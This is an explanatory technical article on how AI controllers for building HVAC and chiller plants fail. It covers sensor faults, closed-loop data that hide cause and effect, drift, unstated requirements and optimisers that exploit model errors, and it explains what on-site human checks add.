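# Human checking of AI control in buildings and energy systems

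## How buildings are controlled, and where AI and human checks enter

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in large buildings runs under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and local controllers adjust valves and fans in response. A computer system called the building management system (BMS) connects them, reading the sensors and commanding the equipment. For decades engineers have written the rules that these systems follow. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now takes over some of that work by forecasting energy demand, choosing operating temperatures, shifting consumption to other hours and warning of equipment faults. Even modest improvements can matter, because space cooling alone accounts for around 10% of world electricity demand, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using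 Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022).

The software relies on data that describe a building only in part. There may be no sensor to detect that a valve has jammed or a tenant has moved out. Many people in the field conclude that someone qualified has to check the software on site. Srivastava (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Energy Management Control Systems*, a brief from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, treats human oversight as essential but cites no test of that claim. Whether oversight is essential, and what it costs, are empirical questions. The answers depend on which decisions the software makes and what a person could check them against.

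### From a sensor to the BMS

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of control methods, uses building NE01 at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada as its reference case. The building has four storeys, about 20,000 square metres of floor and ten air-handling units, the machines that condition air and blow it through ducts. The seventh unit serves six classrooms and an office area. Its dampers mix outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, and a fan draws the mixture through a filter and over two coils of pipe, one carrying hot water and the other cold.

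A sensor measures the temperature of the air leaving the coils. A local controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value, and opens or closes a water valve to reduce the difference, called the error. The sensor then measures the new air temperature, and the controller makes another correction. Most such controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, in which the correction depends on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Other control loops in the same unit regulate the duct pressure and the share of outdoor air, and each room has its own loop.

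The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an American reference site, describes three levels in such a network. Field controllers control single areas and devices, system controllers run major equipment such as an air-handling unit, and the BMS is the top level, where operators read alarms and trends and set schedules. A system controller can keep running if it loses contact with the BMS. All three levels act on sensor readings, so if a room sensor reads 2°C too low, the heating loop will keep the room 2°C too warm, and the BMS will show the room at its setpoint.

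### A chiller plant and its sequence of operations

The cold water for the coils comes from a chiller plant. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that moves heat from the chilled-water loop to a second loop of condenser water. Pumps carry the condenser water to a cooling tower, usually outdoors, where evaporation removes the heat. Running the plant requires setpoints for both water temperatures and the pump pressure, and a decision about how many chillers to run. These choices affect one another. For example, colder condenser water takes more fan power in the tower but reduces the power the chiller needs.

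In most plants a sequence of operations settles all this: fixed rules, written by engineers, for when equipment runs and at what setpoints. The engineering society ASHRAE (2021) publishes a model sequence in an addendum to its Guideline 36. The plant starts if it has been off for at least 15 minutes, the schedule allows it, a coil valve somewhere has generated a request for cooling and the outdoor air is above a lockout temperature, typically 60°F (16°C). To determine how many chillers to run, the controller first calculates the cooling load:

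load in tons = water flow in gallons per minute × (return temperature − supply setpoint) ÷ 24

A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW. Suppose a plant has two 500-ton screw chillers, one of them running, with a flow of 960 gallons per minute, a setpoint of 44°F and water returning at 55°F. The load is 440 tons, or 88% of the running chiller's capacity. The second screw chiller starts after the load has been above 80% for 15 minutes, unless the load is already falling quickly. If the return sensor reads 2°F low, the calculated load drops to 360 tons, or 72%, and the second chiller stays off. As a failsafe, ASHRAE's sequence starts the next chiller anyway once the supply water has been 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes. The commentary gives a failed flow meter or temperature sensor as one reason for this failsafe.

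Setpoints can also change by rule. *HVAC energy-saving strategies*, an article in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes a controller that checks every chilled-water valve, typically every 30 minutes. If the high-priority valves are all open 70% or less and the medium-priority ones average 50% or less, the building has spare cooling capacity, and the controller raises the water setpoint by 0.5°F. If the high-priority valves are all open 90% or more, or the medium-priority ones average at least 75%, it lowers the setpoint by 0.5°F. In the article's example, the setpoint ranges from 42°F to 48°F.

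Some settings in a control sequence must be determined on site. ASHRAE leaves the opening time of a chiller's isolation valve for people to determine in the field, because a valve that opens too fast can trip the chiller. For the maximum pump pressure, its example procedure has a technician open the control valves beyond the pressure sensor, raise the pump speed until design flow just reaches every coil, and compare the BMS reading with a handheld gauge. Conventional control also depends on such on-site checks, which predate AI control.

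### What AI adds

A load forecast is the least intrusive addition. The U.S. Department of Energy describes models that relate metered energy use to weather, time and occupancy, then use a weather forecast to predict energy use over the next 24 hours or several days. An operator can read the forecast without acting on it, but it can also inform decisions, such as when to start the chillers the next day.

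A supervisory controller chooses setpoints itself and leaves the local controllers to reach them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *A Primer on Organizational Use of Energy Management and Information Systems (EMIS)* (2021) distinguishes optimisation software from fault detection software by two-way communication. Optimisation software reads data from the BMS and writes setpoints back, whereas fault detection software only reads. An error in optimisation software changes how the building runs within minutes, while one in fault detection software wastes staff time or leaves a fault in place.

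Demand response means changing when a building uses electricity, or how much it uses, in response to a price or a request from the grid. The utility may signal a request, or the building's managers may cut demand on their own to lower the bill. AI software can forecast the price and the load, then cool the building early or let temperatures drift for an hour.

Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software searches equipment data for signs of faults and suggests causes. An ordinary BMS alarm reacts to one reading out of range, while FDD checks several readings against each other and can detect, for instance, that a heating valve and a cooling valve are open at once in the same unit. It usually suggests several possible causes, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory notes that choosing among them takes further data analysis or an on-site inspection. Predictive maintenance schedules repairs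 from a forecast of when equipment will fail or degrade. For example, the Department of Energy describes a heat exchanger whose falling heat transfer shows that its tubes will need cleaning.

Srivastava also includes assistants built on large language models, which answer technicians' questions using manuals and sensor data and can make simple changes to schedules and setpoints. None of these tools makes up for poor equipment. Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) and optimisation software need digital controls and equipment in fairly good condition, but many older buildings still run partly on compressed-air controls.

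### Two ways of choosing setpoints

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from fresh measurements. The simplest model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give for a room treats it as a leaky store of heat:

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q_HVAC + Q_internal + Q_sun

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, R is the resistance of walls and windows to heat flow, and the Q terms are heat from the HVAC equipment (negative when it cools), from people and appliances, and from the sun. The controller uses the equation to predict the effect of many candidate plans and picks the cheapest one that keeps the room comfortable. It needs good values of R and C, forecasts of weather, occupancy and often prices, and a reliable temperature reading.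 If C is 2 kWh per degree and an unplanned meeting adds 2 kW, the room warms one degree per hour faster than the plan assumed. Replanning corrects part of such an error. Detailed physical models of whole buildings take far more work than this equation, and Luo and colleagues consider the effort hard to justify in many older buildings.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by rewarding actions that lead to good results, such as low energy use. It needs a lot of data but no hand-built physical model. Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, built an RL controller for chiller plants. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, with the plant's energy use as a penalty. One plant yields only about 300 such samples a day. Even years of old records are of limited help, because a fixed sequence does much the same thing whenever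 conditions are the same, so the records contain little about what other settings would have done. An RL controller therefore has to try unfamiliar settings on the live plant, as the chiller controller did about 5% of the time, or practise in a simulator, which requires somebody to build a model.

### How much authority the software has

In advisory mode, the software recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. Fault detection works this way almost by definition. Setpoint advice can too, but if a plant controller made a new recommendation every five minutes, the operator would have no time for anything else. Advisory mode therefore suits decisions that come up daily or weekly.

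When automatic control runs within limits set by engineers, people make most of their judgements beforehand, in setting those limits. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 constraints on the controller's actions. At one plant, for example, chilled-water setpoints had to stay between 40°F and 52°F. The BMS ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. The conventional control sequence ran until a BMS operator switched control to the AI. It resumed automatically if the AI controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand. This return to conventional control, known as fallback, is possible only if the conventional sequence still works.

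Under full automatic control, the software acts without approval or operating limits set by an engineer, and the only remaining safeguards are the protective devices in the equipment itself. An RL controller that replaces the PID loop and moves the valves directly comes closest to this. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe RL that only tunes a PID loop, works alongside MPC or chooses setpoints, and each arrangement requires a different degree of authority over the equipment. A product described as "autonomous" does not necessarily run under full automatic control. Srivastava, for example, uses the word for a system that adjusts the running times of shops' rooftop units through their existing management system.

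### Who checks, and what they can find on site

The controls engineer writes the sequence and the limits, and can check in person whether a valve moves when the BMS commands it to. A commissioning agent tests on site that equipment, sensors and controls work as intended, and can compare the building's own sensors with a calibrated instrument. The service technician opens the machine to find the cause of a warning, such as scale on the tubes or a worn bearing. Srivastava puts the cost of a typical technician's visit at $750 to $1,500.

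The facility operator runs the building from day to day, hears the complaints and knows which storeroom has become a server room. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but found it very difficult to list all the constraints beforehand. The energy manager tracks meters, bills and savings across the site, and can walk the floors to find out why consumption changed. In smaller organisations, one person may do several of these jobs.

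Automated checks can also find faults that people miss. The Department of Energy points out that when one part of a system compensates for a fault in another, occupants may stay comfortable and not complain, but fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) can still detect the fault in the data. Automated tests can cover all the equipment in a building, whereas customary sampling leaves up to 90% of it untested. People also introduce faults. An operator may replace an automatic setting with a manual one and leave it in place after the reason for it has passed. FDD tools search for these overrides, among other problems. Consulting-Specifying Engineer recommends that controls vendors supply a graphic of the setpoint logic, because operators who understand the logic are less likely to override it.

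### Data, actions and savings

Checking the input data means testing whether the readings match the building. With Trane and a facility manager, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically implausible readings, sensors stuck on one value and constants in the wrong units. Software can catch many of these problems, but it can also hide missing data, because some energy management tools fill gaps in meter data with modelled values. The tools typically tag these values so that users can tell them from measurements. Readings that are wrong but plausible are harder to catch, and doing so often takes a second instrument.

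The software's predictions and actions need a different test. A technician can open a machine to check a fault warning, and an operator can confirm that the equipment carried out a command and that the rooms stayed comfortable. People can do some of this testing before the software acts. Luo and colleagues tested their model against relationships that HVAC experts already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. Early versions failed because their predictions did not change when the number of chillers did.

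The energy saving claimed for an AI controller depends on a baseline, an estimate of what the building would have used without it. Analysts usually fit the baseline to past meter data and weather, then count the difference between the baseline and actual use as the saving, a procedure called measurement and verification. Suppose the baseline is 1,100 MWh for a year in which the building used 1,000. The apparent saving is 100 MWh. If a tenant who used 60 MWh a year left just before that year began, and nobody adjusted the baseline, only 40 MWh of the saving can be due to the controller. The claimed saving would then be 2.5 times the true figure, even if every sensor was accurate and every setpoint sensible.

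## Why a model that fits its data can fail in the building

Developers usually judge a model by its error on past data kept out of training. A low error means the model can reproduce the building's records under the old controls. But a controller also needs correct readings, a sound prediction of what an unfamiliar setting would do, a building that still behaves as it did in the records, and a goal that covers everything the owner cares about. Any of these can be missing even when the error on past data is low.

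### Wrong measurements

The outdoor share, x, of the air that an air-handling unit supplies determines how much fresh air people get. Where nobody can measure the outdoor airflow directly, engineers calculate x from three temperatures. Leaving out moisture, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write the mixed-air temperature as the average of the outdoor and return streams, weighted by flow:

T_mixed = x × T_outdoor + (1 − x) × T_return

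Solving for x gives:

x = (T_return − T_mixed) ÷ (T_return − T_outdoor)

With return air at 22°C, mixed air at 19°C and outdoor air at 10°C, the outdoor-air share x is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If the mixed-air sensor reads 1°C high, the result is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. A controller with a target of 25% would then open the outdoor damper until the BMS showed 25%, but the true share would be 33% and the unit would be heating more outdoor air than needed. If the sensor reads 1°C low, the BMS still shows 25% but the true share settles at 17%, so the rooms get a third less fresh air than the designer intended.

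The error in x equals the sensor error divided by the difference between return and outdoor temperature, so it grows in mild weather. At 20°C outdoors, a true share of 25% gives mixed air at 21.5°C. The faulty sensor shows 22.5°C, and the formula returns −25%. Software can reject that value because it is impossible. The 17% on the 10°C day is harder to catch because many units do run at 17%. According to LEEDuser, a forum on green building, ASHRAE's Standard 111 requires a difference of 14–28°C between outdoor and return air for acceptable accuracy. The difference on the 10°C day is only 12°C.

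A constant offset like this one is called bias. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of HVAC faults, distinguishes it from drift, where the error grows over time, and from freeze, where the reading stays the same even when the true value changes. Suppose the mixed-air sensor freezes at 19°C and the outdoor temperature then falls to −2°C. The calculated share drops to 12.5% although the damper has not moved. The controller opens the damper, but the reading does not change, so the controller keeps opening it until freezing air reaches the water coils. A frozen reading can go unnoticed for a long time because a well-controlled temperature also changes very little.

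Mislabelled points cause similar trouble. If an installer swaps the labels of the return-air and mixed-air sensors, the formula gives −33%, which software can flag. If the label points to the mixed-air sensor of the unit next door, and that sensor happens to read 20°C, the formula gives 17% again.

Statistical monitoring can miss a temperature error of about 1°C. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) added an error of that size to two days of temperature data, and a standard method flagged only 7.36% of the 1,032 faulty samples. A refined version with separate models for different operating conditions did much better.

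A technician can warm a sensor by hand and watch which value moves on the BMS, which exposes a wrong label or a frozen reading within minutes. To check for bias, the technician compares the sensor with a calibrated thermometer, preferably at several places in the duct, because the air may be unevenly mixed. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recommends logging the outdoor, return and mixed air temperatures every 5 to 30 minutes, along with the supply temperature and the damper and cooling-valve signals. An engineer can also close the outdoor damper fully; the mixed-air and return-air temperatures should then match. Software could run that test too, but a damper that leaks cold air and a sensor that reads low produce the same mismatch, so somebody has to look inside the unit to tell which is at fault.

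### Records without variation

Perfect sensors would still leave a second problem, which comes from the way controllers produce data. Let y be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds 22°C, and u the cooling power in kW. Leaving out the weather, the excess one time step later is:

y_next = a × y − g × u

Here a is the share of the excess warmth that remains, and g is the cooling effect of one kW. Suppose the true values are a = 0.95 and g = 0.1, and the existing controller supplies 2 kW for every degree of excess. Then u = 2y in every row of the log, and y_next = 0.95y − 0.2y = 0.75y. A model with a = 0.75 and g = 0, in which cooling does nothing, fits this log perfectly, and so does a model with a = 0.55 and g = −0.1, in which cooling warms the room.

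Ten more years of the same log would not distinguish the three models, because every row follows the same rule. A single departure from that rule would distinguish them. For example, if the cooling is off when the room is 2°C too warm, the models predict that the room will be 1.9, 1.5 and 1.1°C too warm, respectively.

This is the difference between correlation and causal effect, and it is hard to avoid under feedback control because the controller reacts to the same quantity it influences. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to industrial data, gives the example of a distillation column, where returning more condensed liquid to the column makes the product purer. The plant's records showed the opposite correlation, because the operators and the controller returned more liquid whenever purity fell. A building's records can show a similar reversal, because cooling runs hardest when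 rooms are warm.

A model can forecast a room's temperature accurately and still get the effect of heating or cooling wrong. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) compared a standard neural network with one constrained by physics. The standard network had a lower average error in forecasting room temperature, 0.36°C against 0.75°C for the constrained one, but it predicted that more cooling would make the room warmer. In *BuilDyn* (2026), Koch, Krug and colleagues trained a model on a simulated year of ordinary heating control and had it predict the effect of different heating levels over the next 15 minutes. It got the direction of the temperature change right in 76% of cases, compared with 96% for the same type of model trained on data in which the heating was deliberately ramped up and down. That test covered one simulated building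 on one winter night, though the team reports similar patterns at other times.

Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, reports that a simple physical model with fitted constants got the direction of cooling effects right only 1% of the time in simulations of Phoenix. The model also forecast poorly there. It forecast best in the Chicago heating simulations, where it got 93% of the directions right, so Wang is only partly correct to present the Phoenix result as a failure of the model with the best forecasts. The result does show that a physical form doesn't prevent such errors if the constants come from closed-loop data.

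In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested general forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of time series, on simulated heat pumps. They measured the response gain, which is 1 if the predicted effect of a changed setting has the right size and 0 if the prediction ignores the change. Longer logs lowered the forecast error but did not reduce the shortfall in gain. Given 21 days of data from ordinary operation, one model forecast the room temperature accurately but predicted no effect from making the heating water 6°C warmer. A plain linear model recovered a good part of the effect from the same log. Ordinary records can therefore contain information about how a building responds to a changed setting, but they are an unreliable source of it, and the forecast error does not show whether a model has captured the response.

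The effect on control is clearest in *Very Exciting* (Raisch, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which trained neural networks on 64 simulated houses and used them for model predictive control (MPC) in 32 others. Networks trained on ordinary operation had the lowest errors on ordinary test data, 0.03–0.08°C. When the controller used them to choose the heating, their errors rose to 1.1–3.6°C. Their average penalty score, which combines discomfort, heating and abrupt changes, ranged from about 4,600 to 81,000. Networks trained on deliberately varied heating had higher errors on the ordinary test, 0.14–0.34°C, but their average penalty scores were between 607 and 737.

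The remedy is to vary the settings on purpose, which engineers call excitation. Wang's method needs one to three days of it. *Comparison of behavioral systems theory and conventional linear models* (2023) lists its drawbacks in an occupied building as actuator wear, violated limits and less comfortable rooms. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, add that a controller learning on a live plant has to explore cautiously, so the data it gathers vary little. An engineer who knows the building can pick a weekend and a safe range, change one setpoint, and compare the measured response with the predicted one. A much easier check, which needs no experiment, is to test the model's answers against known relationships, as Luo and colleagues did with the number of chillers.

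### Buildings that change

A model that is accurate at first can become inaccurate later, and *Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In feature drift, the inputs move outside the range of the training data but the building responds as before, as when a model trained in winter is used in summer. In concept drift, the building's response changes, for instance after a retrofit or a change of occupants. Fouling, the build-up of scale or dirt in a chiller's heat exchangers, is also concept drift, because it then takes more electricity to reach the same water temperature.

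Recalibrating a sensor can also make a model's predictions worse. If the model was trained on readings that were 1°C too high, its constants compensate for that error, and they will be wrong for the corrected readings until somebody retrains the model. Luo and colleagues' chiller-plant data contained both slow drift and sudden jumps from recalibration.

A three-month test in a small office went wrong in both of the ways that Raisch, Langtry and colleagues describe, one after the other. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a thermal model trained while students worked in the office. The students then moved out, and the researchers installed heat lamps in their place. The lamps gave off less heat than the model allowed for, so it predicted room temperatures that were too high. The reinforcement learning (RL)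 controller, trained on those predictions, kept cooling the room even though it was below its upper temperature limit.

The researchers retrained the model and the controller on data from the weeks with lamps. On 11 March the weather was much warmer than anything in those weeks. The room's temperature rose above its setpoint in the afternoon, but the controller shut the cooling off. The first repair had helped cause this failure, because dropping the outdated data also dropped the warm days. Retraining the controller on all the historical data fixed it. The paper covers one office and shows only example days. Still, the first diagnosis depended on knowing that people had left and lamps had replaced them, which the temperature record did not show.

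The corresponding human check is mostly to report changes to whoever runs the model. The service technician has to say when they have cleaned the tubes or replaced the sensor, and the facility operator has to say when a tenant has moved out. For rare weather, which nobody reports this way, an engineer can compare the forecast with the range of the training data and return to conventional control for the day if the forecast falls outside it.

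### Requirements nobody wrote down

The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues had limits on its actions and 24 limits on the results of those actions, such as temperatures that should not go too high. It could keep to the limits on results only as far as its predictions were right. The facility managers had never had to state their requirements so exactly. Some of the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out steps that the conventional sequence routinely took, which the engineers noticed when they compared the two controllers' decisions.

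People tend to notice an unnecessary constraint because the controller stops or the savings shrink, but a missing constraint can increase the savings. Suppose a unit supplies 4 cubic metres of air per second, a quarter of it outdoor air at 10°C. Warming that outdoor air to 22°C takes about 14 kW. If the controller cuts the outdoor share to 10%, the heat needed falls to about 6 kW and the room temperature does not change. This counts as a clear success under an objective that includes only energy and temperature, even though the air in the rooms gets worse.

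The same problem arises with hygiene and equipment life. Storing hot water at a lower temperature saves energy, but it can let Legionella bacteria grow. Starting and stopping chillers to follow the load closely can save electricity but also wear out the machines, so Luo and colleagues did not let a chiller switch more than once every two hours. In the small-office test, the reward had six terms, for room temperature, limits on actions, coil energy, airflow, comfort and smooth operation. No term measured carbon dioxide or humidity, so any protection for air quality had to come from the limits on airflow.

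A better model does not help here. It would more accurately predict the energy saved by closing the damper, but the controller would still close it. Somebody has to compare the controller's objective with the building's purpose. Managers recognise violations more easily than they can list them, so it makes sense to show them proposed actions before the controller carries them out, particularly actions the old sequence never took. Measuring carbon dioxide in a full meeting room also helps.

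### How optimisation selects errors

The model errors described so far could fall in either direction, but optimisation favours settings whose energy use the model underestimates. Suppose 100 different settings would all use 100 kW, and the model's predictions for them average 100 kW with a standard deviation of 3 kW. The optimiser picks the setting with the lowest prediction, which will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at 92.5 kW. The model therefore predicts a saving of 7.5% when the true saving is zero.

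The gap grows as the optimiser compares more settings. Luo and colleagues' controller scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step. With that many independent errors of the same size, the lowest prediction would be about 13 kW too low. Similar settings have similar errors, so the real gap should be smaller. But errors are usually largest where there are the fewest records, and searching for the lowest prediction leads the optimiser to those settings.

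In the house simulations by Raisch, Koch and colleagues, the network with the worst cost heated the houses only half as much as the best one (283 units against 577) and had a discomfort penalty of about 81,000 against 30. It seems to have predicted that the houses would stay warm with little heating. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) found a similar failure in a simulated chemical reactor, where a plan optimised on a learned model exceeded a pressure limit of 300 kPa although the model had predicted that the pressure would stay within it.

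*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one control strategy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, for large sets of strategies, practically every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. The theorem shows only that such a reversed pair exists. A controller may not choose the worse strategy, and the difference may not matter. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen size.

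Some experimental evidence supports short planning horizons. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted rewards stayed close to actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. Building controllers have less room to shorten the horizon because walls and water tanks store heat for hours. A controller that cools a building before an afternoon price peak has to plan across those hours.

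This failure is the easiest in this section to detect from data. If metered energy use is repeatedly higher than predicted for the settings the optimiser chose, the optimiser is selecting settings for which the model's predictions are too low. An energy manager or software can make this comparison once a week. The manager contributes by making sure that the meter covers the right equipment and by running the old controls for a few days as a comparison.

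### How far software can check itself

Each of these problems has a technical answer, but the answers cover different things. Many developers would object that a good enough combination of them would make visits by a person unnecessary.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, and disagreement between them is a measure of uncertainty. Luo and colleagues made their controller avoid actions on which the models disagreed, which is a sensible defence against unfamiliar settings. This method cannot expose an error that all the models share. If they were all trained on data from the mixed-air sensor that reads 1°C high, they will agree on the wrong share of outdoor air. They may also agree that cooling has no effect, if the logged data are consistent with that. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent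 model errors from being exploited. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a preprint, warns that building models can remain "confidently incorrect" as work patterns shift and sensors drift. It proposes automatic drift detection with fallback to simpler control, which should catch sudden changes well.

A robust controller is designed for the worst case within stated limits of error. Suppose an engineer allows for 1°C of error in the mixed-air sensor. On the 10°C day, the controller has to aim for a calculated share of 33% to be sure of 25%, and the true share may be as high as 42%. On the 20°C day, the same allowance amounts to 50 percentage points in either direction, which makes the calculation useless. The method works, but the building uses extra energy every cold day because of an uncertainty that one visit with a thermometer could mostly remove. Someone also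 has to choose the limit, and a controller designed for 1°C of error will fail if the sensor is 3°C out.

Models with built-in physics avoid the worst mistakes about cause and effect. Wang fixes the direction of the heating or cooling effect in the model's structure, and in the small-office test the network always predicted that more cooling would make the room cooler. It still failed when lamps replaced the students, because a model can get the direction right and misjudge the size of the effect or the influence of other heat sources. The strongest counter-evidence comes from Raisch, Koch and colleagues, whose best network was trained with varied heating in simulated houses. In simulated houses it had never seen, it cut costs by 36.9% compared with a conventional controller, without any local experiment. If this holds in real buildings, nobody will need to disturb the occupants to train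 a model on the effects of heating. However, the simulations had perfect weather forecasts and no sensor faults.

Continual learning updates a model as new data arrive. In simulated houses with retrofits and changes of occupancy, the best method that Raisch, Langtry and colleagues tried predicted temperatures 34.9% more accurately than a model that was adjusted to the house once and then left unchanged. Updating is nearly all that is needed when new tenants move in, except just after the change, when data are still scarce. But it can be the wrong response to a fault. A model that keeps adapting to a fouled chiller will learn to predict the higher electricity use, so the rise will no longer stand out as an error even though the tubes still need cleaning. Meter data alone may not show whether the building has changed permanently or has a fault.

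Software can correct some sensors. *Virtual calibration of a supply air temperature sensor* (2013) covers rooftop units whose sensor misreads because the air temperature around it is uneven and the furnace radiates heat onto it. The method calculates the true temperature from other measurements and learns a correction for each heating stage and damper position, so it relies on those measurements being right. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) proposes control that keeps working with faulty sensors, and criticises earlier methods for assuming a constant bias or a fault in only one zone at a time.

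That leaves errors that are consistent with every reading the software has, and requirements that are missing from its objective. Neither requires someone to watch the controller all day. Calibration can follow a schedule, and a review of the objective is due when the building's use changes. Extra instruments can also replace some of this work. A second mixed-air sensor, or a carbon dioxide sensor in each meeting room, supplies some of what a technician would otherwise measure. The amount of on-site checking needed therefore depends partly on what sensors cost compared with visits. Visits can also introduce errors, since a technician who takes a single reading in badly mixed air may replace a good sensor value with a worse one.

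## Simulation and laboratory tests

Developers can catch some of these errors in simulation or laboratory tests, before a controller reaches an occupied building. Much of the research stops at this stage. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 2,892 papers on model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) for HVAC, and only 4% described a field demonstration. Most published savings figures therefore come from simulators.

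### Simulators, hardware in the loop and test buildings

A building simulator calculates temperatures and energy use from a description of the walls, equipment, weather and occupants. The controller connects to the simulator instead of a BMS. For example, *Sinergym* links RL algorithms to the simulator EnergyPlus, and *ADAPT* (2026) uses it with a model of a data centre. At each step, often 5 to 15 minutes long, the controller receives the current temperatures and returns its settings, and the simulator calculates what happens until the next step. The researcher can simulate a whole year and then run the same year again with the reference controller, the conventional one that the AI has to beat. This isn't possible in a real building because the weather never repeats exactly.

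A simulator also lets a bad design fail harmlessly. *From Data to Valves* (2026) warns against rewarding a controller for using less energy than its target, because the controller can then earn reward by keeping a valve closed while comfort drops sharply. A few simulated days would reveal this flaw.

Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong on site. Otoo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, list sensor errors, slack in valves and dampers, worn equipment, changing schedules and unpredictable occupants. The simulated equipment may also differ from what the building has. Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, modelled the walls and windows of a real teaching building in Turin but replaced its five rooftop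 units with one central air-handling unit. This let them compare reinforcement learning with standard rules for such units, but the resulting saving does not predict what the real building would save.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the control devices are real and the heating or cooling plant is simulated. *A generic framework and strategies for integrating AI into building automation systems* (2025), a study from Hong Kong, connected two control stations running AI software to a BMS testbed and a simulated HVAC system. Control stayed stable under various critical conditions, and energy use fell by 7.66%. The test showed that the software can run on real control stations and work with a BMS, which a pure simulation cannot show. Because the plant was simulated, the 7.66% saving was not tested against problems in real equipment, such as sticking valves.

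A test building has real equipment, air and weather, but no people. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a two-storey test building with ten zones, built to resemble a small American office of the 1980s. Lights, humidifiers and heaters stand in for the occupants, so nobody opens a window, complains or brings in a fan heater. The building also has more than 200 sensors, far more than a small office normally has. Even so, connecting new control software took careful checking by hand. Yoon, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control Logic into Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, report that the same kind of measurement had one identifier in the BMS and another in the data logger. The team also had to check which values the software could overwrite.

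### An average saving of 40%

Otoo and colleagues reviewed 143 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and report an average energy saving of 40% compared with "baseline cases". In some studies the baseline was fixed rules, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or a simple on/off switch, and in others it was MPC or another AI controller. Otoo and colleagues caution that the same RL controller may look much better against simple rules than against well-tuned MPC, and that the savings are not directly comparable.

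The percentages also refer to different kinds of energy. One study in the review cut a classroom's fan energy by 51.4%, and another cut an office's cooling energy by 31.6%. If fans used a fifth of the classroom's HVAC energy, the 51.4% cut would reduce the HVAC total by only about 10%. An average of such percentages does not predict how much any owner would save.

A weak reference controller can distort the result further. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports a simulation in which one RL controller used 6,034 kWh a year, 27.6% less than the 8,330 kWh used by the rule-based reference. But at least one zone was outside 20–26°C for 46.6% of the time under the reference controller and 37.8% under the RL controller, and few tenants would accept either level. A second RL controller reduced this to 15.4% but used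 only 2.4% less energy than the reference, so most of the larger saving was available only to a controller that left comfort poor.

Of 130 studies that Otoo and colleagues checked for deployment, 8 had gone on to a field site or testbed. One of the eight used BOPTEST, a framework for testing controllers in simulation, so at most seven were tested outside simulation. Seven tests are far too few to support an average over more than a hundred studies, but this does not prove that the simulated savings are too high. One of the tested controllers, in Singapore, reportedly saved 58.5% in an office and 36.7% in a lecture theatre.

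### Better rules compared with RL

The tests at Oak Ridge are more informative because they compared RL with good conventional rules from ASHRAE's Guideline 36 as well as with the original control. One of these rules, trim and respond, moves a setpoint in the energy-saving direction at a fixed rate until enough zones request more cooling. In Yoon and colleagues' version, a zone sends two requests if it has been 2°C too warm for two minutes, and three if it has been 3°C too warm. The controller ignores a single request so that one room that is hard to cool cannot determine the supply temperature for the whole building.

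*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) reports that average hourly HVAC energy use fell by 45% under the Guideline 36 rules and by 66% under reinforcement learning (RL). A building can run only one controller at a time, so the two were tested in different weather. The researchers therefore also used a calibrated model of the building to estimate annual savings, which were 42% for the rules and 54% for RL.

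In the short-term measured tests, energy use was 55% of the original control's under the rules and 34% under RL, so RL used 38% less energy than the rules. In the model, over a full year, the figures are 58% and 46%, which reduces RL's advantage over the rules to 21%.

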